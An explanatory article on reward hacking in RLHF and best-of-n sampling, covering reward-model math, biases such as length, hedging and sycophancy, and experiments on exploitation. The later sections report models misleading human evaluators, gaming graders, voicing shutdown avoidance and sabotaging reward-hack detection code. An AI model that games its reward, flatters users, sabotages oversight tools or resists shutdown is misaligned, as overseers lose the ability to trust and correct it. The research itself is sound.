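# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the trade-off between inference compute and quality in language models

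## Learned rewards, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. A language model first learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Good prediction does not make a model follow instructions or keep to the truth, so developers add further training, called post-training. In RLHF, people compare answers that the model has written, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

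The reward model's score is an estimate of quality, and it is sometimes wrong. A search for high scores will therefore also find answers that the reward model overrates, and a harder search can find more of them. Researchers call the exploitation of these errors reward hacking. It can happen during training, and it can also happen without training in best-of-n sampling, where a developer generates many answers to one question, scores them and shows the user only the top scorer. Generating the answers uses inference compute, the computation spent on answering a prompt once training is over. Both methods use computation to raise the score, so the developer has to work out how much they can optimise an imperfect reward before the answers stop improving.

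### From demonstrations to a reward model

The historical example of the RLHF pipeline is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process step by step. The models are small and old by present standards, but the order of the steps has lasted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, presents the same sequence as standard.

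About 40 contractors hired by OpenAI wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model being optimised is called a policy, written π. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. The model trained on the demonstrations is the reference policy, π_ref, which is the starting point for all the later stages.

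Good demonstrations for a model to imitate are expensive, and Liu and colleagues point out that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer that a contractor could write out. Most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

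The reward model learns from these pairs. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer that predicts the next token, and put in its place an output that produces a single number. Call that number r̂(x, y), the proxy reward for answer y to prompt x. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

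P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)]))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A score difference of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, a difference of 2 means 88%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. The probabilities depend only on these differences, so adding 100 to every score would leave them unchanged, and a score of 5 means nothing without another score to compare it with. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scale so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

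Training the reward model means choosing the weights that make the contractors' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the contractor's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower.

The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. In a test with separate groups of labellers, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. A reward model could thus predict a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller could, but it still missed more than a quarter of them. Some of those misses come from noise in the labels. Systematic errors, where the reward model scores a whole kind of answer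 too high, are more serious for the next step.

### Optimising the policy

The last step needs a measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point, and KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler; K for short) supplies one. Take an answer that the new policy has written and ask how many times more probable it is under the new policy than under the reference policy. Take the natural logarithm of that ratio. The average of these logarithms, over the answers that the new policy writes, is the KL divergence, and its unit is the nat:

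K = KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y from π of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Two identical policies have K = 0. If every answer the new policy writes has doubled in probability, K is log 2, or 0.69 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of optimising a stand-in for the real goal, considers drawing answers from the reference policy until one falls inside a chosen subset. The KL divergence of this procedure is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability, so it is log 100, about 4.6 nats, if the subset is the top 1% of answers. Because K is an average over the new policy's answers, it can rise only modestly when the policy stops giving some of its old answers, but it rises a lot when the policy writes things that the reference policy would almost never write.

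For the reinforcement-learning step Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The model answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changed the model's weights so that high-scoring answers became more probable, while restraining the size of each change. The core of the objective was:

maximise E[r̂(x, y)] − η · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

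The first term is the expected proxy reward. The second penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy, weighted by the regularisation strength η, which papers often write as β or τ. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. They also trained the models they named InstructGPT on some ordinary text prediction during this stage, which reduced the drop in performance on public language benchmarks.

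The objective has an exact solution, and it shows what η does. The best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y) / η)

Scoring 1 point above another answer multiplies an answer's relative odds by 2.7 when η = 1 and by about 22,000 when η = 0.1. A small η therefore lets modest differences in score override the reference policy almost completely, whether those differences reflect quality or reward model error. PPO only approximates this solution, and experiments are needed to determine how much the penalty protects true quality in practice.

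The whole procedure clearly improved InstructGPT's answers. Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

One current shortcut through this pipeline is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Liu and colleagues discuss at length and which drops the separate reward model. DPO rearranges the exact solution above to express the reward in terms of the best policy, as η times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt, so developers can fit the policy to the comparisons directly, as if it were a reward model. The labels now often come from a language model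 acting as judge, which is far cheaper than hiring people, though any bias in the judge passes into the training.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without training the policy against it. The reference policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early use of the method on summaries, describes it as "effectively a mildly optimized policy requiring no training".

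Best-of-n sampling can be called a policy because the answers it selects follow a different distribution from π_ref. A short calculation gives the KL divergence of that distribution from π_ref.

Assign each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference policy's answers that score below it. If ties never happen, a single answer from the reference policy is equally likely to have any rank, so its rank has density 1 everywhere. The best of n answers has a rank below u only when all n of them do, and the probability of that is u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, n·u^(n−1). Since the single answer had density 1, this expression is also the ratio in the definition of KL divergence, the number of times by which selection has made an answer of rank u more probable. Hence:

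K = average of log(n·u^(n−1)) = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u)

The averages run over winners. The average of log u under the density n·u^(n−1) is −1/n, which leaves:

K = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4, that is 1.39 − 0.75, or 0.64 nats. The ratio n·u^(n−1) never exceeds n, so selecting among four answers can make an answer at most four times as probable as before, whereas reinforcement learning has no built-in limit on this increase.

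*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also shows that the win rate, the chance that the selected answer outscores a single fresh answer from the reference policy, is at most n/(n + 1). This is the selected answer's average rank when there are no ties.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate on the proxy reward |
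|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | over 99.99% |

Most of the gain in win rate comes at small n. Each doubling of n doubles the compute needed for generation and, once n is large, adds only about 0.7 nats of KL divergence from the original model. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarising typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need some 60,000 answers per prompt to move that far. At small n, best-of-n can compete well with reinforcement learning. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions using web searches, did better with best-of-64 than with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts visited many more websites than one.

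The formula for K is exact when the scores have a continuous distribution, so that no single answer has positive probability and no two answers tie. Language models break that condition because they choose from a finite set of tokens and can repeat themselves, but many papers still used the formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound for a model with finitely many possible answers and no tied scores. Their counterexample to equality is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the good answer nearly every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. At n = 4, the true divergence is 0.46 nats, but the formula already gives 0.64.

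They also showed that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million and n = 16, the error is below 0.0005 nats, which is negligible. With the same δ and n = 1,000, the bound is about 2 nats, which is too loose to be much use. The formula is a good approximation at ordinary values of n for long free-form answers, where an exact repeat is very unlikely, but it can be badly off for yes-or-no questions.

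Even a correct K can mislead in comparisons between methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran both reinforcement learning and best-of-n against reward models of the same kind and found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence to achieve its gains. A policy can drift in ways that don't affect the reward, which raises K without improving anything, and a small, well-aimed change can transform behaviour at a low K. They concluded that KL divergence is a good measure of optimisation within one method but a poor one for comparing the amount of optimisation between methods.

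### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both increase the proxy reward r̂. Developers want to increase the true reward r*, the actual quality of the answer, which nobody observes directly. Two terms with different meanings describe how these rewards diverge.

Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy reward that comes from exploiting its flaws, without a matching rise in the true reward. Overoptimisation is the regime in which further gains in the proxy reward lower the true reward. For example, suppose both rewards are on the same scale, and training raises the proxy reward from 0 to 2 but the true reward only from 0 to 1, because half of the apparent gain comes from padding that the reward model overrates. This is reward hacking, but users still get better answers than before. If further training raises the proxy reward to 3 but lowers the true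 reward to 0.7, the policy is overoptimised, and the developer would have done better to stop earlier.

A gap between the proxy reward and the true reward gives a developer reason to improve the reward model, but not to stop optimising unless the true reward is falling. The proxy reward alone doesn't show whether this is happening, because it rises either way.

A good test score does not show that a reward model will stay accurate under optimisation. Liu and colleagues stress that a reward model learns from answers drawn from one distribution, and that optimisation then changes the distribution. The new policy may concentrate on answers that were rare or absent in the comparison data, so the reward model needs to be accurate on the answers that optimisation favours. A reward model that is right about 95% of ordinary answers can be wrong about most of the answers it scores highest.

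### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks do not need a learned reward. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against unit tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes RLVR as keeping the RLHF objective but replacing the reward model. According to *PaperGym* (2026), a paper on training models to write research plans, RLVR has become the dominant form of post-training for reasoning.

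Reward hacking was one reason the Chinese company DeepSeek used fixed rules instead of a neural reward model to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of its reasoning model R1. The rules rewarded correct answers and a required format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's development, quotes the developers' concern that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking in the large-scale reinforcement learning process". They had also tried using a learned model to reward individual reasoning steps, and gave it up partly for the same reason.

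The reward from a programmatic check is usually 1 or 0 and carries little noise, but on a hard problem the model may almost never earn a 1, and then it has nothing to learn from. The check also covers only a narrow part of quality. A test of the final number doesn't check whether the explanation was clear, and no program can certify that advice was tactful. Liu and colleagues therefore treat verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, which is still needed wherever quality is a matter of judgement.

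Rubrics fall between the two. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, which a language model acting as judge applies one at a time. The judge is itself a learned model, so a policy in training can exploit its blind spots, as *PaperGym* notes. The word "verifier" is used for everything from a unit test to a model acting as judge, so calling something a verifier doesn't guarantee that it is reliable.

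### More answers or longer answers

Developers can use more inference compute by having the model produce more answers to the same prompt, as in best-of-n, or a longer answer that works through intermediate steps before reaching a conclusion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, presents the second option as a setting and uses the name DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its "maximum reasoning effort mode".

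Generating sixteen answers takes about sixteen times as much compute as generating one, plus the compute to score them, but they can be generated in parallel, so the user need not wait much longer. A long answer does take longer, because the model generates it one token at a time. A system can also combine the two methods by sampling several long answers and choosing among them.

Best-of-n sampling and single long answers also use the reward at different times. Best-of-n needs a scorer at inference to choose among the answers, and if that scorer is a learned reward model, each additional answer is another chance to find one that it scores too highly. A single long answer needs no scorer at inference, but the model learned to use the extra length during post-training, where the reward was either a learned score or a programmatic check.

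## Flaws in reward models that trained models exploit

A reward model can use anything that helps it predict people's choices. If the chosen answers in the comparison data are a little longer than the rejected ones, the reward model may give extra points for length. A policy in training can then gain those points by writing more. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), groups flattery, politeness and formatting with length. All of them tend to accompany high scores, and a policy can produce them more easily than it can improve the substance of an answer.

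A biased reward model does not always produce a biased policy. The policy has to show the favoured feature often enough during training for the reward to reinforce it, and the KL penalty may limit how far the policy shifts towards it. Researchers therefore have to measure both how the reward model scores answers and how a policy behaves after training against it. They have done both for length, but for most of the other biases below they have measured only the reward model.

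### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the length bias from the comparison data to the trained policy. They used Llama-7B, a small and now old model, and three sets of comparisons. The first contained human judgements of long answers to general questions, collected for WebGPT. The second contained pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, with the more upvoted answer counted as better. The third contained dialogues in which a language model had written both good replies and deliberately unhelpful ones.

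| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Generated dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward model score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
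| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The preference data favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's prediction on each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs, it never learned to score the two answers very differently. Its confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, including most of the confident predictions that were wrong. Length came to dominate the scores because it was easier to learn than other signs of quality.

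PPO then made the answers longer in all three settings. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length alone, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers of similar length and compared scores within each group. Almost none of the gain remained on the WebGPT data, but about half remained on Stack Exchange, perhaps because the answers there were already close to the maximum length before training.

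The last two rows of the table come from a more drastic test, which replaced the learned reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. A panel of language models imitating human annotators rated the resulting answers about as highly as those from ordinary RLHF, so the learned reward had added very little beyond what a word count could supply. Any bias towards length in the panel can't fully explain this result. On the WebGPT questions, the policy trained on length won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty mattered here, because it penalises repetitive padding more than richer description.

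Balancing the data by length did not work reliably. It worked well on Stack Exchange, where the policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's and the judges preferred them to those of standard PPO. But on the WebGPT data, the balanced reward model predicted choices barely better than chance, and on the dialogues its scores still correlated with length at 0.62.

### Biases in five newer reward models

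Developers have since taken more care over their comparison data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., ICML 2026) tested how much that had helped, using five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which share a training procedure but start from different language models. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is a 2023 model that the OpenAssistant project built on a small network called DeBERTa. At the time of testing, the Llama-based Skywork model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores good answers above bad ones.

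| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Scores a correct answer above a wrong one: normal / padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama, 8B | 89.4% | 75% / 68% | 27 points | 31% |
| Skywork, Qwen, 8B | 85.4% | 85% / 71% | 23 points | 24% |
| Allen Institute, Llama, 8B | 79.8% | 81% / 56% | 23 points | 58% |
| Skywork, Qwen, 0.6B | 69.8% | 79% / 68% | 31 points | 43% |
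| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 26.4% | 50% / 84% | 9 points | 63% |

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues paired wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems with correct ones. Each correct answer came in a normal version, averaging 171 words, and a padded version, averaging 477. The DeBERTa model did no better than guessing with the normal version, but it scored the padded version above the wrong answer 84% of the time, showing a bias toward length. All four newer models had the opposite bias. Padding cut the accuracy of the Allen Institute's model by 25 percentage points, so it scored the wrong answer above the padded correct one more than 40% of the time. The developers of these newer models had curated their data to stop rewarding length, and they apparently overcorrected. It is reasonable for a reward model to mark down padding, since few readers want it, but not so heavily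 that it prefers a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

People who compare answers quickly tend to approve of confident ones, even when they are flawed, and the reward model learns this from their choices. Fein and colleagues tested for this by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers. A sensible reward model would lower a correct answer's score slightly for the hedge and raise a wrong answer's score, because the hedge warns the reader. Across four sets of questions, hedging the correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The problem was most extreme in the top-ranked Skywork model. On multiple-choice mathematics, it scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it in only 0.7% of cases, and it scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one in only 26.5%. With such a reward model, a policy gets a lower score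 for expressing doubt, whether its answer is right or wrong.

**Sycophancy** is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. It can enter a reward model's training data when people favour answers that agree with them. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the right option highest, then added a user's guess to each question. When the guess was wrong, the reward models preferred it on 24% to 63% of these questions.

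Not all of that is deference, because the DeBERTa model's scores were also unstable. Even when the user's guess was right, the model scored the right option highest only 60% of the time, though it had done so on every one of these questions before the guess was added. The Allen Institute's model shows deference more clearly, since its scores favored the user's guess 99.6% of the time when the guess was right and 58% of the time when it was wrong.

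**Answer order.** The order in which a question lists its options can affect a reward model's score, even though the model scores each answer separately. Fein and colleagues listed the options in a sentence and moved the correct one from first to last. This changed the accuracy of the top-ranked Skywork model by 24 percentage points on grade-school mathematics but did not change it on BIG-bench, a broad collection of tasks. The DeBERTa model did better when the correct option came last, and the other four models did better when it came first.

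**Formatting and model-specific style.** According to Wang and colleagues, policies pick up formatting habits because the comparison data regularly favored certain layouts. Fein and colleagues tested for a subtler effect, whether reward models favor answers that sound like a particular language model. For 4,800 answers, they calculated how probable each one was under a given language model compared with its typical probability under nine others, then checked whether the reward rose or fell with that difference. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in either direction, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models, or 4% to 16% of the variation in how it ranked answers.

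A likely source is the comparison data, much of which contains answers by models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A policy built on the same language model as its reward model could then be rewarded for its own style. But the correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, because an answer to which a strong model assigns high probability may also be a better answer.

### Removing a bias from a finished reward model

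Fein and colleagues also tried to take these biases out without retraining. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, the vector h. To find the part of h that encodes hedging, they averaged the vectors of many hedged answers and subtracted the average for the same answers without the hedge. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p. They then replaced each vector by

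h − α(p · h)p

before computing the score. With α = 1, this deletes everything in h that lies along p, and the score can no longer depend on it.

This worked well for hedging. Hedges had lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 points, and the loss fell to less than 2 points in every model. In two models, accuracy was slightly higher on hedged answers. On padded correct answers, the Allen Institute's model recovered from 56% to 75%, but the top-ranked Skywork model barely changed. The effect on answer order was large for DeBERTa and small or absent for most of the others.

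The method failed for sycophancy. Agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong seem to lie along much the same direction, so removing that direction damages both. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the correction reduced how often the Allen Institute's model gave in to a wrong suggestion from 50% to 36%. But it also reduced how often a correct suggestion fixed an answer the model would otherwise have got wrong, from 83% to 37%. On the mathematics questions, the model gave in to wrong suggestions more often than before. Fein and colleagues conclude that some biases are simple enough to correct this way, while others are entangled with useful judgement.

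Correcting for length, order and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The paper's statistical test supports only the weaker claim that the loss is under 5 points, which is roughly the gap between first and fifth place in the ranking.

In a trial closer to real use, the reward models selected the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions. The length correction almost eliminated the correlation between length and score, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy against the corrected reward models, so it is unknown whether a policy would improve or just exploit a different flaw.

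### High scores for meaningless text

These biases concern text that a person might plausibly write, but some reward models also give high scores to nonsense. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for strings that the top-ranked Skywork model would score highly, with no KL penalty to keep the search near ordinary language. The search produced a jumble of repeated fragments, bits of code and words from several languages. This gibberish averaged 33.6 in one version of the experiment and 43.8 in another, while GPT-5's answers to the same prompts averaged 17.5. In the second version, all 800 strings outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. A Skywork model built on Qwen failed in the same way.

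Random strings, by contrast, averaged −3.4, and none beat GPT-5. So the reward model overrates only some very rare nonsense, which the search found. Even the best accuracy on RewardBench 2 therefore doesn't predict how a reward model will score text far from its training data.

The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF is a strong defence against this particular failure. Suppose the reference policy would give each token of a 2,000-token jumble a probability of 1 in 10,000. A policy that wrote the jumble almost every time would be about 18,000 nats from the reference policy. With η = 0.04, the value that Singhal and colleagues used, the penalty would be more than 700 points, against a gain in reward of about 26. The same penalty does little to prevent longer answers or a more confident tone, because the reference policy already writes such answers quite often. The flaws that remain exploitable in practice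 are therefore more likely to be those that reward normal-looking text.

### Errors in human judgement

A reward model that scores gibberish highly has failed to predict human judgement, since anyone who read the gibberish would reject it. Developers can catch this problem by looking at the outputs, and new human comparisons of those outputs would teach the reward model to score them lower. But if the people comparing outputs judge wrongly, even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would reproduce their mistakes, and more comparisons from the same people would only confirm them.

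In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether policies learn to exploit human mistakes, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each.

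For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy against a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments, and another against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. A pilot study had shown that people also checked programs with a few simple tests.

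The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes for each program. The students could run the code and write their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and none knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF |
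|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators approved more answers because the wrong ones had become more convincing. With the task-specific reward model, their error rate was 58.5%, worse than random guessing. Lack of effort doesn't explain their errors, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

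The evaluators' comments suggest how the answers misled them. After RLHF, the reading model's made-up evidence was more believable and its arguments for a wrong answer were consistent, whereas the earlier model's arguments sometimes switched from one option to the other. The programming model's code had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made it hard to check by reading. Evaluators relied on running tests instead, and the wrong programs often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote.

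Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment used models far less capable than today's, and evaluators with more time or expertise might be harder to mislead. The reward for programs was also crude, and developers could improve it by adding harder tests. The reading results are more worrying because those reward models were trained on ordinary preference data.

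### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists several training changes behind the update, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

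OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive numbers. A trial that measures whether users like the answers will not reveal flattery, because users like flattery. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment, so the case doesn't establish how much of the damage came from the ratings alone.

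### Whether exploitation spreads to other behaviour

Wang and colleagues report growing evidence that learning to exploit one reward can make a model behave badly elsewhere, which is a more serious problem than padded answers. Two experiments from 2025 show how this can happen.

For *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) collected more than a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the grading of short, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to imitate the examples. The models then gamed new tasks and chose less knowledgeable graders when they had a choice. GPT-4.1 also gave some answers unrelated to grading, including fantasies of ruling as a dictator and attempts to avoid being shut down. Taylor and colleagues called their evidence preliminary because the models copied written examples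 rather than discovering the exploits through reinforcement learning.

Anthropic used a setup closer to real training in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming environments that allowed cheating, taken from Anthropic's production runs. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

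After ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed this. More varied RLHF prompts worked better, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model then still cheated, but the instruction largely stopped the cheating from leading to other misbehaviour. Because the model had help finding the exploits, the experiment is better evidence of what can follow once a model cheats regularly than of how often training leads to regular cheating.

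### Score exploitation in more recent models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on small grid puzzles with two scores, one visible to the agent and a hidden one that measures what the designer wanted. In one puzzle, GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, took a shortcut through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present, and earned 28 points on the visible score but only 13 on the hidden one. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller open models on the puzzles with reinforcement learning, only the visible score rose, because the models settled on a rewarding habit before finding the safe route.

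Part of this gap may exist because the prompts did not explain the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told one large Qwen model to complete laps in a racing puzzle, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. A reasoning model from the same family scored 48 without that instruction, so the instruction accounted for only part of the difference.

The problem also affects measurements of current models. METR, which estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, reported in June 2026 that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

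## How true quality rises and then falls as optimisation increases

A flawed reward model can still improve a policy for a while. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) showed this with human judges. The researchers trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in under 48 tokens and wanted to know how hard they could optimise against a reward model before its scores became useless.

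### Human judgements of optimised summaries

The researchers used PPO to train a series of policies against one reward model, giving each policy a different weight η on the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' own authors. Under light optimisation the summaries improved. Under heavier optimisation the reward model kept predicting further improvement, but the labellers liked the summaries less and less. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

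Small changes in η had a large effect on how far the policy moved from its starting point. It ended 3.8 nats away with η at 0.10, 9.4 nats away at 0.07, and 19 nats away at 0.05. The most heavily optimised policy whose samples the paper prints was about 250 nats away. Its summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, but in bizarre language. Several described someone who "stubbornly postponees" a task and ended with "pls halp".

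The same rise and fall appeared with ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The researchers ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post, choosing the winner by ROUGE or by a learned reward model. Human approval peaked earlier and much lower with ROUGE than with the reward model. So the pattern isn't limited to neural reward models, and a better proxy allows more optimisation before quality falls.

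The reward model was less accurate on optimised summaries, probably just because they were harder to tell apart. The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with labellers on 69.7% of comparisons between summaries from a model trained only on demonstrations, and on 62.3% of comparisons between summaries from the policy trained with feedback. The labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%.

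### A reward model in place of the human judges

These results establish the shape of the curve, but they come from a handful of policies. Researchers need precise measurements for many policies and many reward models to fit a formula, and each measurement takes many human comparisons because differences near the peak are small. Gao and colleagues avoided the need for human comparisons by replacing the labellers with a "gold" reward model, whose score they defined as the true reward.

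Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which was trained on human comparisons, as their gold model. They generated pairs of answers to ordinary instructions with a policy from the GPT-3 family and labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, producing 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They kept 10% of these for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n, and scored its answers with the gold model as optimisation increased. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold score to have a variance of 1.

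The design treats the gold model's labels as correct even when they are wrong, so it measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this its main limitation. The second gap can arise when human labellers choose an answer that only appears to be right, as they did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

The synthetic labels are also less noisy than human ones. The gold model always labels the same pair the same way, whereas the InstructGPT contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, so they may make some of the same errors. If they do, the experiment would understate how much a real policy could exploit its reward model.

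One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", tested with a proxy of 12 million parameters. The results show how best-of-n proceeds and how fallible the gold model is.

| Answers sampled (n) | Highest-scoring answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
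| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

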